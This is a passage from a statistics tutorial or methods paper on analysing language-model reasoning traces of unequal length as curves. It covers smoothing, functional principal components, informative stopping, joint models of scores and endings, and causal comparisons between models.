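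Finally, researchers should report the comparison with and without warping, and under at least one simple warp as well as the flexible one.

| Without warping | After warping | Warps by group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves differ | Curves agree | Differ | The groups differ in timing |
| Curves differ | Curves differ | Similar | The groups differ in height |
| Curves differ | Curves differ | Differ | Both, or the split is not determined |
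| Curves agree | Curves differ | Similar | Scattered timing hid a real difference, or the warp fitted noise |

For the last row, the shuffled traces and a separate signal can help decide between the two explanations. If the difference appears only under the most flexible warp, fitted noise is more likely.

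## Functional data analysis for curves of unequal length

Registration belongs to functional data analysis, the branch of statistics that treats a whole curve as one observation. Its other methods smooth curves, find the main ways in which they vary, and relate them to conditions and outcomes. Most of them start from the model

$$x_{ir}(t) = f_{ir}(t) + \varepsilon_{ir}(t),$$

where $x_{ir}(t)$ is the recorded score at token $t$, $f_{ir}$ is a smooth function that nobody observes directly, and $\varepsilon_{ir}(t)$ is noise that is independent from one token to the next. If a probe score reads 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 at three neighbouring tokens, the model interprets this as a slowly changing quantity near 0.4 plus noise.

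### Smoothing with a roughness penalty

To estimate the smooth function, analysts usually write it as a weighted sum of simple building blocks called basis functions. B-splines are a common choice. Each is a small bump that covers a short stretch of the time scale and overlaps with its neighbours. With $p$ basis functions $B_j(t)$, the analyst chooses the weights $a_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \Big(x(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j B_j(t)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=3}^{p} (a_j - 2a_{j-1} + a_{j-2})^2.$$

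The first part measures how far the curve is from the data, and the second penalises bends. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 lie on a straight line, so their penalty is zero, whereas weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 have a penalty of $0.64\lambda$. With a very large $\lambda$ the curve is a straight line, and with $\lambda = 0$ and many basis functions it fits the noise.

Hernández-Amaro, Durbán and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Physical Activity Profiles in COPD Patients*, suggest a Fourier basis for periodic data, wavelets for data with strong local features, and B-splines for smooth signals whose slopes matter.

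The spacing of the basis functions also matters. If every trace gets 30 basis functions, they are about 17 tokens apart in a 500-token trace and 133 tokens apart in a 4,000-token trace, so long traces come out smoother. Placing one every 50 tokens and using the same $\lambda$ throughout smooths all traces to the same degree.

### Principal components of curves

Two functions describe a set of smooth curves. The mean function $\mu(t)$ is the average at each token, and the covariance function $G(s,t)$ measures whether traces that are above the mean at token $s$ also tend to be above it at token $t$. Functional principal component analysis uses the covariance function to find the shapes that account for most of the variation around the mean:

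$$f_{ir}(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_k \xi_{irk}\,\phi_k(t), \qquad \xi_{irk} = \int \big(f_{ir}(t) - \mu(t)\big)\,\phi_k(t)\,dt.$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a component, a shape that all traces share. The component score $\xi_{irk}$ (not to be confused with a probe score) measures how much of that shape a trace contains. Suppose researchers record the probe score at four tokens and find two components:

| Token | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
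|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Component 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Component 2 | −0.67 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| One trace | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The trace differs from the mean by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying these differences by each component's values and summing gives scores of 0.30 for component 1 and 0.22 for component 2. Component 1 adds 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 to the mean at every token, and component 2 adds an amount that rises from −0.15 at the first token to +0.15 at the last. The trace is therefore on average 0.15 above the mean, and it climbs 0.30 more than the mean does between the first and last tokens.

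The sign of a component is arbitrary. Software could return component 2 with all its signs reversed, and the second score would then be −0.22. Comparing component scores between two groups therefore requires using the same set of components for both.

Components are ordered by how much variation they explain, which may not match how well they separate the groups. The difference between correct and incorrect traces may lie mainly in the fourth component, and an analyst who keeps only three would miss most of it. Timing variation is also a problem, because it takes many components to describe a single jump that occurs at different tokens in different traces.

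### Pooling pairs of positions from incomplete curves

The formula for a component score requires the whole curve. Yao, Müller and Wang (2005), in *Functional Data Analysis for Sparse Longitudinal Data*, developed a method for curves with only a few irregular measurements each. It has four steps:

1. Pool the measurements from all curves and smooth them to estimate the mean $\mu(t)$.
2. For every pair of measurements on the same curve, at positions $s$ and $t$, multiply their deviations from the mean. Smooth these products into a surface to estimate $G(s,t)$. Leave out the products of a measurement with itself, because they also contain the noise variance $\sigma^2$.
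3. Compute the components $\phi_k$ and the variances $v_k$ of their scores from this surface.
4. Predict each curve's component scores from the measurements it does have.

The prediction in the last step is a conditional expectation, the expected score given the data:

$$\hat\xi_k = v_k\,\phi_k^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu).$$

Here $x$, $\mu$ and $\phi_k$ are vectors of the measurements, the mean and the $k$-th component at the positions where the curve has data. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the value of $G$ at each pair of these positions, with $\sigma^2$ added on the diagonal.

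The formula pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean. Suppose traces differ only in their overall level, and both the level and the noise have a variance of 0.04. For a trace with $n$ measurements, the formula multiplies the average deviation from the mean by $n/(n+1)$. If the average measurement is 0.3 above the mean, the predicted deviation is 0.15 with one measurement and 0.27 with nine. Two groups with the same true level can therefore have different average predictions if one has shorter traces. To compare groups, it is better to include group as a predictor in a regression model for the curves than to compare predicted scores.

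In simulations by Yao and colleagues with one to four measurements per curve, approximating the integral directly gave a squared error of 2.32 for the reconstructed curves, and conditional expectation reduced it to 1.33. With 30 to 40 measurements, the error fell only from 0.286 to 0.259. The benefit is therefore likely to be small for probe scores at every token. The method is more useful when each measurement takes a lot of compute, as with Cochran's entropies or Zhou and colleagues' forced answers.

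Yao and colleagues also applied the method to data from 283 men with HIV on the percentage of their immune cells that were CD4 cells. Each man had between 1 and 14 measurements, with a median of 6. The first component, roughly the overall level, accounted for 76.9% of the variation. A contrast between very early and very late measurements accounted for another 12.3%.

The predicted curves cover the whole time scale, and Yao and colleagues suggest using them to fill in missing data. For a trace that hit the cap, the prediction forecasts how the score would have continued, but a trace that ended naturally has no missing data to fill in.

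### When stopping depends on the score

Yao and colleagues assume that the number of measurements on a curve is unrelated to their values and positions. If a researcher reads a score every 512 tokens, the trace's length determines the number of measurements, so the assumption means that long and short traces have the same scores. *Functional Linear Regression for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2021) similarly requires the observed part of a curve to be independent of the curve itself, and *Simultaneous Inference for Partially Observed Functional Time Series* (2026) notes that earlier work on partially observed curves does the same.

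Using the same token cap for every trace causes no problem here, but natural endings can. Suppose 100 traces have constant scores, 50 at 0.8 and 50 at 0.4. Between tokens 1,000 and 2,000, 40 of the high-scoring traces and 10 of the low-scoring ones end.

| | Token 1,000 | Token 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated mean | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Estimated variance | 0.040 | 0.026 |

The mean falls although no trace's score does, as with any survivor average. The estimated covariance between scores at the two tokens is also wrong, because the method can compute it only from the 50 traces that reach token 2,000, which gives 0.026. Combined with the two variances in the table, this gives a correlation of 0.8, although each trace has the same score at both tokens.

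A single number describes each trace completely, but a principal component analysis of these estimates finds a second component that contrasts early with late scores and accounts for about 9% of the variance. A researcher might misinterpret it as a tendency of some traces to gain confidence and others to lose it. The false component arises because the variance at token 1,000 comes from all the traces and the other two estimates come from half of them. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' data, 358 traces would provide pairs of readings at tokens 512 and 1,024, but only 151 would provide pairs at tokens 512 and 4,096.

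Yao and colleagues tested the method on 92 yeast genes, keeping only 1 to 6 of the 18 measurements per gene. The mean and components remained close to those from the full data. But they chose the measurements at random, so the test met the assumption by design. Shi, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Functional principal component analysis for longitudinal data with informative dropout*, warn that ignoring informative dropout can bias the mean, the covariance and hence the components. Some corrections reweight the data, and others model the curve and its stopping time together. A simpler option is to analyse a fixed cohort.

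### Letting the mean and covariance depend on length

Another way to avoid mixing different groups is to estimate a separate mean and covariance for each total length $N$:

$$\mu(t, N) = E[x(t) \mid N], \qquad G(s,t,N) = \text{Cov}\big(x(s), x(t) \mid N\big), \qquad s, t \le N.$$

In the example, traces that end between the two tokens have a mean of 0.72, and those that run past token 2,000 have a mean of 0.48. Both mean curves are flat, as they should be, and the false component disappears.

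*Variable-Domain Functional Principal Component Analysis* smooths the covariance across lengths as well as positions, which is useful for traces because few have exactly the same length. Its examples are daily health scores in intensive care and recordings of body movements. *Variable Domain Multivariate Functional Principal Component Analysis* (Hernández Amaro, Durbán and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several curves per subject, such as a patient's temperature and blood oxygen. It finds the components of each curve separately, then models how the component scores are related at each length. For traces, the curves could be several probe scores or several directions in the hidden state.

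Hernández Amaro and colleagues compared their method with sorting curves into 5 or 10 groups by length and cutting each curve to the length of the shortest in its group. In one setting with 100 simulated subjects, the reconstruction error was 0.27 for their method, 1.40 with 5 groups and 1.53 with 10. The study did not test linear stretching, which would have been a natural comparison because, for one of the two simulated variables, the components had the same shape in every curve after stretching.

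These methods need each trace's natural length, so they cannot use capped traces. They also compare traces of equal length, which leaves out any effect a condition has by changing trace length.

### Regression with the curve as the outcome

When a study compares conditions, the curve can be the outcome of a regression:

$$x_{ir}(t) = \mu(t) + c_{ir}\,\beta(t) + b_i(t) + e_{ir}(t) + \varepsilon_{ir}(t).$$

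Here $c_{ir}$ is 0 for traces under condition A and 1 for traces under condition B. The mean curve under A is $\mu(t)$, and $\beta(t)$ is the difference between the two conditions' means at each token. The question curve $b_i(t)$ is shared by all traces of question $i$, and the trace curve $e_{ir}(t)$ is the smooth remainder specific to one trace. The last term is token-level noise. Statisticians call the question and trace curves random because the model treats them as draws from a population of curves and estimates how much they vary.

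*Functional Additive Mixed Models* (Scheipl, Staicu and Greven, 2012) sets out a general version that standard mixed-model software can fit. Random curves can be nested, like traces within questions, or crossed, as when several models answer the same questions. Without a random curve for each trace, the software would treat 1,000 tokens from one trace as 1,000 independent observations.

The question curve matters for the same reason. Suppose a researcher has 50 questions with 32 traces each, and that at some token the scores have a variance of 0.04 between questions and another 0.04 between traces of the same question. Treating all 1,600 traces as independent gives the mean a standard error of $\sqrt{0.08/1600} = 0.007$. The correct value is

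$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{50} + \frac{0.04}{1600}} = 0.029,$$

which is four times as large. Generating 320 traces per question would reduce it only to 0.028. Using 100 questions with 16 traces each would reduce it to 0.021 for the same number of traces as before.

If both conditions use the same 50 questions, with 32 traces each, the question curves cancel out of the difference between conditions, which then has a standard error of 0.007. Leaving the question curves out of the model would give 0.010, which could hide a real effect. But conditions rarely have the same effect on every question. *Generalized Functional Additive Mixed Models* (2015) includes a functional random slope, which gives each question its own effect curve. If these effects have a variance of 0.01 across questions, the standard error of the average difference rises to 0.016.

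Including a question curve also helps when traces end early, but it does not solve the problem completely. In the earlier example with constant scores, the survivor averages at token 1,500 were 0.40 for model A and 0.64 for model B, only because A had just its hard questions left. Suppose 80% of the variance in scores is between questions, and consider this token alone. A regression with a random question curve then estimates A's mean over all 100 questions as

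$$0.40 + 0.8 \times (0.64 - 0.40) = 0.592,$$

so the gap falls from 0.24 to 0.048. With ten traces per question from each model, it would fall to about 0.006. Some gap remains because the regression assumes that question curves are unrelated to the condition, which is not true of the traces still running. Giving each question its own fixed curve removes the gap entirely, since only questions with traces from both models then affect the comparison.

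The number of effect curves that a dataset can support depends on the number of independent units, not on the number of measurements per unit. *Functional data analysis characterizes the shapes of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave* relates mortality curves from 20 Italian regions to 12 regional characteristics. Models with many terms were unstable and overfitted the data, so the study examined the characteristics one at a time. In a study of traces, the independent units are usually the questions.

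### Regression with the curve as a predictor

Researchers may also want to know which part of a trajectory predicts whether the answer is correct. In ordinary functional regression, a coefficient curve $\beta(t)$ gives each position a weight, but every trajectory has to have the same length. Gellar (2015), in *Functional Regression Methods for Densely-Sampled Biomarkers in the ICU*, describes a method that Gellar and colleagues first published in 2014, called variable-domain functional regression. For the probability $p_i$ of an outcome, the model is

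$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + Z_i\gamma + \frac{1}{N_i}\int_0^{N_i} x_i(t)\,\beta(t, N_i)\,dt,$$

where $Z_i$ holds ordinary predictors. The weight $\beta(t, N)$ depends on both position and total length, so token 400 can count for more in a 500-token trace than in a 4,000-token one. A smoothness penalty ensures that traces of similar length get similar weights.

Suppose the weight rises in a straight line from −5 at the start of each trace to 5 at the end. A trace with a constant score contributes 0 to the log-odds. A trace whose score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 contributes 0.5, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6.

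The estimated weights can also suggest which time scale the effect follows. If the weights depend only on $t$, the effect follows the number of tokens since the start. If they depend on $t/N$, it follows the fraction of the trace completed, and if they depend on $N - t$, it follows the number of tokens left.

Gellar applied the method to 520 intensive-care patients who stayed between 1 and 173 days. The trajectory was a daily score of organ failure, and the outcomes were death in hospital and, for survivors, physical impairment at discharge. All the models also included length of stay, age, sex and an index of earlier illness. The table shows how well each model ranked patients who were not used to fit it, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

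| Predictor | Death | Impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.893 | 0.798 |
| Curve in days, weights vary with length | 0.919 | 0.784 |
| Stretched curve, same weights for all lengths | 0.934 | 0.797 |
| Stretched curve, weights vary with length | 0.936 | 0.784 |

Using the whole curve improved predictions of death but not of impairment, and letting the weights vary with length improved predictions by almost nothing over the stretched curve alone. The weights for death were highest at the end of the stay, which is not surprising because very ill patients' stays often end in death. For traces, large weights near the end could likewise mean only that the probe detects an answer the model has already reached.

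The weights are easy to misread because each describes the effect of one position with the rest of the curve held fixed. Gellar compared two hypothetical patients with the same scores late in their stay, one with a temporary peak in organ failure halfway through and the other with a temporary dip. The last model in the table gave the patient with the peak a 61% chance of dying and the patient with the dip an 86% chance. Similarly, a negative weight early in a trace would not show that correct traces start with lower scores.

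Hernández-Amaro and colleagues' study of lung patients refines the method by smoothing each trajectory before the regression and allowing different amounts of smoothing across positions and across lengths. In simulations, the refined method estimated the weights more accurately than Gellar's unstretched version in every setting, though predictions often improved only slightly. The confidence intervals were less reliable for curves with fewer than 20 points.

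The same simulations included ordinary regression on curves registered to a common length. In one setting, its prediction error was 3.04, compared with 1.36 for the new method. Linear stretching should have done well there, because the true weights depended only on the share of the curve completed. In Gellar's simulation with weights of the same form, a model with stretched curves and one set of weights performed best. The poor result may therefore come from how the study registered its curves.

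For reasoning traces, the regression should include a smooth function of length as an ordinary predictor, because length alone predicts correctness. The fair baseline is a model that uses length and the mean probe score as predictors. Because the weights depend on the final length, the method can describe finished traces but cannot monitor a model while it is writing.

### Hidden states with thousands of coordinates

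These methods work on one curve or a few, so researchers first reduce the dimension of the hidden states. With 4,096 coordinates at 100 positions, the covariance would have about 84 billion distinct entries. With 10 directions, it has about 500,000.

Principal component analysis of the hidden states can lose a difference between groups even when it keeps nearly all the variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and the same mean in both groups, while another has a variance of 1 and group means two standard deviations apart. Keeping only the first direction retains 99% of the variance but loses the difference between the groups.

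A probe keeps only the direction that separates the labels it was trained on, so a flat probe score does not show that the hidden state stopped changing. Measures of movement lose the direction of change. For example, *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* reduces hidden states to the distances they move, so two traces that move equally far in opposite directions get the same values.

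One check is to repeat the analysis with, say, 10, 40 and 160 directions chosen using separate questions. If a difference between groups appears only with 160, it lies in directions that vary little from trace to trace.

### When token-level data are too jagged

The smooth model can fail for individual tokens. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026), a study of reading difficulty, finds that at the layer used for prediction, the direction in which the hidden state moves hardly carries over from one word to the next, and concludes that the language model effectively computes each word afresh. This is good reason to distrust slopes between neighbouring tokens, but it does not rule out slow changes in level. In a random walk, for example, nearby positions are strongly correlated even though the steps are uncorrelated.

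If the underlying function changes slowly and the noise is independent across tokens, half the average squared difference between values at neighbouring tokens estimates the noise variance. Subtracting this from the total variance around the mean curve estimates the variance of the smooth part. For example, if the noise variance is 0.035 and the total is 0.040, the smooth part has a variance of 0.005, or about 12% of the total. Smoothing can still recover it, because averaging 100 tokens reduces the noise variance to 0.00035.

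Correlated noise is a bigger problem. Digits and symbols cluster in equations, so a probe that responds to them will give high readings for dozens of tokens in a row. If noise with a variance of 0.035 has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, averaging 100 tokens reduces it only as much as averaging about 6 independent ones would. The average still has a noise variance of 0.006, more than the variance of the smooth part. The curve also looks smooth, and its rises and falls may only show where the equations are.

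One way to deal with this is to include the type of token in the regression as a predictor that changes along the trace, which *Generalized Functional Additive Mixed Models* calls a concurrent effect. In Yao and colleagues' method, analysts can leave out the products of readings less than about 50 tokens apart, as well as the product of each reading with itself. Another option is to take one reading per sentence, always at the same kind of token, such as the full stop.

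If the underlying score jumps, a smooth curve is inappropriate even after these steps. A smoother that averages over 200 tokens turns a sudden jump into a 200-token ramp, and a more flexible one may add ripples on either side. Wavelets preserve sharp changes better. For a curve with one clear jump, it is simpler to estimate the jump's position and the levels before and after it, then compare those three numbers between groups.

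## Modelling the curve and the stopping time together

A trace cut off by the token cap has missing scores, but one that ended naturally has no later scores to record. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for clinical trials. If a patient dies in week 6, the lung test planned for week 12 is not missing data, because nobody could have carried it out. Researchers must decide how to treat the death when they define the quantity they want to estimate, whereas they deal with missing data in the analysis. Many standard methods fill in both kinds of gap, so their results can include scores that never existed.

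### Why the record stops

Any method that fills in missing scores needs an assumption about why they are missing. The usual one is that, among traces with the same record so far, ending is unrelated to how the scores would have continued:

$$P(N=t \mid N\ge t,\ \text{record up to } t,\ \text{later scores}) = P(N=t \mid N\ge t,\ \text{record up to } t).$$

Statisticians call this missing at random. For traces, a natural name is ending at random.

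Suppose monitoring software stops any trace whose probe score has stayed below 0.2 for 500 tokens. Stopping depends only on recorded scores, so these traces end at random given those scores. Now suppose a researcher records the score only every 512 tokens, and the model stops soon after it finds the answer. A trace in which the model found the answer between two readings may have the same recorded scores as one in which it has not found it. Stopping then depends on whether the model has found the answer, which the recorded scores don't capture, so the traces no longer end at random given those scores.

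Language models are unusual in that one version of the assumption holds by design. At each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, including the one that closes its reasoning, and the software samples from these probabilities. They depend only on the text so far, so natural endings are at random given the complete text. They are usually not at random given only a probe score, because the score leaves out much of the information in the text.

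### Weighting the traces that remain

In the earlier example, 100 traces have constant scores, half at 0.8 and half at 0.4. At token 2,000, 10 of the high-scoring traces and 40 of the low-scoring ones are still running, so the survivor average is 0.48. Inverse-probability weighting gives each remaining trace a weight of one divided by the probability that a trace like it would still be running. That probability is 10/50 for high-scoring traces and 40/50 for low-scoring ones, so the weights are 5 and 1.25. The weighted average is

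$$\frac{10 \times 5 \times 0.8 + 40 \times 1.25 \times 0.4}{10 \times 5 + 40 \times 1.25} = 0.60.$$

In general, the weight comes from the hazards at all earlier tokens:

$$w_i(t) = \prod_{u<t} \frac{1}{1-h_i(u)}.$$

A logistic regression like the one that Bogdanov and colleagues fitted can supply the hazards, with past scores and question difficulty as predictors.

The 0.60 is what the average would be at token 2,000 if the traces that ended earlier had instead continued like similar traces. This makes sense if the researcher's software interrupted the traces, because the later scores would have existed without the interruption. If the model ended them itself, the 0.60 refers to scores that nobody could have recorded, so it has a clear meaning only if the researcher specifies how the model would have been kept going.

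According to *Linear Increments with Non‐monotone Missing Data and Measurement Error*, some statisticians defend such averages as a fairer way to compare treatments when one treatment keeps patients with poor outcomes alive for longer, which lowers the average among its survivors. Others consider them inappropriate for most purposes unless deaths are unrelated to the outcome. The fairness argument also applies to traces, because when a model finishes easy questions quickly, the traces still running are mostly on hard ones.

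The target also depends on which endings the weights account for. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* describes weighting that makes the people still observed stand in for those who dropped out, but not for those who died. Suppose software had also interrupted 20 of the 40 low-scoring traces before token 2,000. The remaining 30 traces would average 0.53. Doubling the weight of the 20 low-scoring traces still running would restore the survivor average of 0.48. Weighting for natural endings as well would give 0.60 again.

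Weighting becomes unreliable when few traces of one kind remain. If only one high-scoring trace were still running, its weight would be 50, half of the total. The effective number of traces, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, would be about 4, compared with 32 in the original example. In simulations, *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* finds that highly variable weights make survival estimates unstable, and that limiting the weights reduces this problem but adds bias. Here, limiting the weight to 10 would change the average from 0.60 to 0.47. Weighting cannot represent high-scoring traces at all if none are still running.

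For natural endings, a researcher can in principle skip the regression and use the model's own probabilities for the closing token. The weighted average then describes a model that is not allowed to close its reasoning. But common sampling settings often rule this out. Suppose the closing token has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has 10%. A temperature of 0.6 raises the 90% to 97.5%. If the software then samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95%, it chooses the closing token every time. No trace continues past such a point, so none can be given extra weight.

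### A joint model for scores and endings

A joint model consists of a mixed model for the scores and a hazard model for the endings. A simple version is

$$x_i(t) = m_i(t) + \varepsilon_i(t), \qquad m_i(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + U_{0i} + U_{1i}t,$$

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\exp\{\gamma c_i + \alpha\, m_i(t)\}.$$

The random effects $U_{0i}$ and $U_{1i}$ give each trace its own level and slope, as the random curves do in functional regression. The condition is $c_i$, the baseline hazard is $h_0(t)$, and the link parameter $\alpha$ connects the hazard to the current value of the smooth score. If $\alpha$ is 3, a score that is 0.1 higher multiplies the hazard by $e^{0.3} = 1.35$. If $\alpha$ is 0, the hazard does not depend on the score.

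The link can be very strong in real traces. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, 30.1% of the traces that would have given a correct answer at token 2,048 ended within the next 512 tokens, compared with 1.7% of those that would have given a wrong one. The odds of ending were about 25 times as high for a correct answer, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 3.2 in a logistic hazard model. This doesn't prove that reaching the answer makes the model stop, because an easy question may lead to both an early correct answer and an early ending.

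Henderson, Diggle and Dobson proposed another link in 2000, in which the hazard depends only on the random effects, meaning how far an individual deviates from the average curve. *Joint modelling of longitudinal and time-to-event data* applies this link to the growth and rupture of aneurysms. Rizopoulos described links to the curve's current value in a 2012 book. *Joint models for longitudinal and time-to-event data*, a review of 65 studies, found that 33 used links involving the overall value of the curve and 27 used random effects alone. The hazard can also depend on the curve's slope, as in *Pattern Mixture Sensitivity Analyses via Multiple Imputations for Non‐Ignorable Dropout*, which models memory and the risk of dementia.

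The choice of link changes what $\gamma$ measures when comparing two models. Suppose model B's scores are 0.2 higher than A's throughout and $\alpha$ is 3. With a current-value link, this difference in scores makes B's hazard 1.8 times as high as A's, and $\gamma$ measures only the remaining difference in hazard. With a link through random effects, $\gamma$ measures the whole difference in hazard. A researcher could therefore analyse the same data and find no effect of the condition on stopping under one link and a large effect under the other.

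A joint model also uses when a trace ends as evidence about its score. Suppose one trace in the example of 100 has a single noisy reading of 0.6, which fits a true level of 0.8 or 0.4 equally well. An ordinary mixed model predicts a level of about 0.60. But 40 of the high-scoring traces and only 10 of the low-scoring ones ended before token 2,000. If this trace did too, the chance that it is high-scoring is 80%, and the prediction becomes 0.72. With thousands of readings per trace, the readings already establish the level, and the ending time adds little. Joint models are therefore most useful for sparse measurements, such as forced answers every 512 tokens.

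The main assumption is that scores and endings are independent given the random effects, as *Joint modeling of blood pressure measurement and survival time of hypertension patients* explains. Reasoning traces can easily violate it. If a score stays at 0.3 until the model finds the answer and then jumps to 0.9 shortly before the end, no combination of level and slope can represent the jump. Frequent readings can reveal this, but no data can show how the score would have moved after a natural ending, or whether an unrecorded feature influenced both the ending and the scores that would have followed.

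Wen and Seaman (2018), in *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness*, warn that a joint model can estimate such a dependence, but that the estimate may be severely biased if the model for the outcome is wrong. They recommend trying a range of values instead. Suppose software interrupted 20 of 100 traces, and half of the comparable traces that continued had a correct answer at the next checkpoint. Let $\delta$ be the effect of that unseen answer on the log-odds of interruption. The odds that an interrupted trace would have been correct are then $e^{\delta}$ times those of the comparable traces:

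| Assumed $\delta$ | Interrupted traces that would be correct | All 100 traces |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |

If a difference between two models disappears within a plausible range of $\delta$, the data don't establish it.

The average curve in a joint model, $\beta_0 + \beta_1 t$, again describes traces as if none had ended. *A Bayesian semiparametric approach for inference on the population partly conditional mean* mentions joint models that predict scores after death and then remove them in a later step. Dempsey and McCullagh avoid creating such scores by first modelling how long individuals survive and then, given the survival time, modelling the measurements with time counted back from the end. If all the traces ended naturally, their model describes only scores that exist.

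### Regression on the traces still running

In 2005, Kurland and Heagerty proposed a regression whose target is the average among people alive at each time. For traces, it models the survivor average:

$$E[x_i(t) \mid N_i \ge t,\ c_i] = \mu(t) + c_i\,\beta(t).$$

The estimation treats each reading as if it came from a separate trace, so a trace's earlier readings don't influence the average after it ends. The standard errors still have to account for similarity between readings from one trace and between traces of one question. This regression requires no assumption about natural endings. If software has interrupted some traces, the researcher can weight the rest as before.

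Applied to the example of 100 traces, the methods give different but correct answers:

| Method | Token 1,000 | Token 2,000 | Traces described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on traces still running | 0.60 | 0.48 | Those running at each token |
| Fixed cohort | 0.48 | 0.48 | Those that reach token 2,000 |
| Weighting for natural endings | 0.60 | 0.60 | All, as if none had ended |
| Mixed or joint model | About 0.60 | About 0.60 | All, as if none had ended |

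Filling in scores can also distort a comparison between groups. In the Swedish twin data in *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death*, a mixed model gave a faster estimated decline in lung function than a regression on the people still observed. The two methods differed more for smokers, because more of them died, so the mixed model also gave a larger estimated effect of smoking on the rate of decline. Similarly, a mixed model fills in more scores for a reasoning model that finishes its traces sooner.

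### Starting from a fixed token

Landmark analysis starts from a token position $L$ chosen in advance. It includes every trace still running at $L$, groups the traces using only what has happened by then, and compares what follows. In landmark alignment, the landmark is instead an event in the text. The comparison of endings after token 2,048 in Zhou and colleagues' data was a landmark analysis.

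Landmark analysis prevents the common mistake of concluding that an event lengthens traces when only the longer traces last long enough to have it. Suppose 50 traces end at token 1,000 and 50 at token 3,000, and the model backtracks at token 2,000 in half of the long ones. Traces with a backtrack average 3,000 tokens and those without one average 1,667, but only because the second group includes the 50 traces that ended before token 2,000. Among the 50 traces still running just after that token, those with and without a backtrack all have about 1,000 tokens left.

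Zheng and Heagerty (2005), in *Partly Conditional Survival Models for Longitudinal Data*, make fuller use of the data by measuring the time remaining from every reading. A trace that ends at token 1,800, with readings at tokens 512, 1,024 and 1,536, contributes three observations, with 1,288, 776 and 264 tokens left. The standard errors have to account for the correlation between observations from the same trace. The model relates the score to the time remaining, using as predictors only information that a monitoring system would have at that reading.

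### Traces that would run that long under both conditions

Neither approach makes the traces of two models comparable, because the questions that remain may differ between the models. Question difficulty plays the same role as age in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, where age affects both survival and later quality of life.

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping people by what would happen to them under each treatment. Some would survive under both, some under only one, and some under neither. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* defines the survivor average causal effect as the difference in outcomes between treatments among people who would survive under both. The counterpart for traces is the target quantity $\Delta_{\text{both}}$, the difference between conditions among traces that would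 reach token $T$ under both.

In medicine, each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody knows which group a patient belongs to. The same problem arises if each question goes to only one of two models. Suppose 60% of A's traces and 80% of B's are still running at token $T$, and in each model half of those would give a correct answer. Both models would then still be running on at least 60 + 80 − 100 = 40% of questions and at most 60%.

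| Assumption | A's accuracy on shared questions | B's accuracy on shared questions | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25–75% | 0–100% | −75 to +75 |
| B reaches $T$ whenever A does | 50% | 33–67% | −17 to +17 |

In the second row, all of A's remaining traces belong to the shared group, as do 60 of B's 80. B has 40 correct traces, so the shared group contains between 20 and 40 of them. The bounds are much narrower, but the assumption behind them, called monotonicity, may be false. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* notes that some patients might survive only without the treatment. Likewise, a model that usually reasons for longer may finish some questions sooner.

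Other assumptions can give a single estimate. Kurland and colleagues assumed that, among people of the same age, whether someone would survive as a man is unrelated to whether they would survive as a woman. They estimated that, among people who would live nine years either way, scores were stable for four years and then fell by 3.7 points in men and 5.0 in women. According to *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, no real experiment could disprove assumptions of this type, and the group that would survive either way may be small or not exist.

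Both objections lose most of their force for language models, because both models can answer every question many times. If the random draws are separate, then for any one question, how long A's trace runs is unrelated to how long B's runs. The assumption that is untestable for patients is true by design. Let $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ be the shares of traces on question $i$ that reach $T$, and $\mu_i^A$ and $\mu_i^B$ their average scores. The effect is

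$$\Delta_{\text{both}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i^A p_i^B\,(\mu_i^A - \mu_i^B)}{\sum_i p_i^A p_i^B}.$$

Suppose that on a hard question, 90% of each model's traces reach $T$, with a score of 0.4. On an easy question, 10% of A's traces and 80% of B's traces reach $T$, with a score of 0.8. The survivor averages are 0.44 for A and 0.59 for B, but the formula gives 0 because the models have the same score on each question.

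### Fresh continuations from a saved point

Researchers can also save a prefix of a trace (its tokens up to some point) and have the model continue from it many times. They can then measure how often the model finishes correctly, how many more tokens it uses, and how its scores change.

Zhou and colleagues used this to measure whether further reasoning makes answers worse. They compare the probability that an immediate answer is correct (the "commitment") with the probability that the final answer will be correct (the "verdict"). Two traces may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now would raise accuracy in the first trace and lower it in the second, so a probe that predicts only the final outcome cannot determine when to stop.

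The experiment started from 379 points in traces by the 1.5B model. Each was the first checkpoint, at or before token 2,048, at which an immediate answer was correct. The researchers selected these points regardless of how the original trace ended. From each point, they sampled four continuations, letting the trace run to at most 4,096 tokens in total, and asked for an answer if the model had not given one by then.

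| Continuations that lost the correct answer | Points |
|---|---|
| None of four | 348 |
| One | 18 |
| Two or three | 10 |
| All four | 3 |

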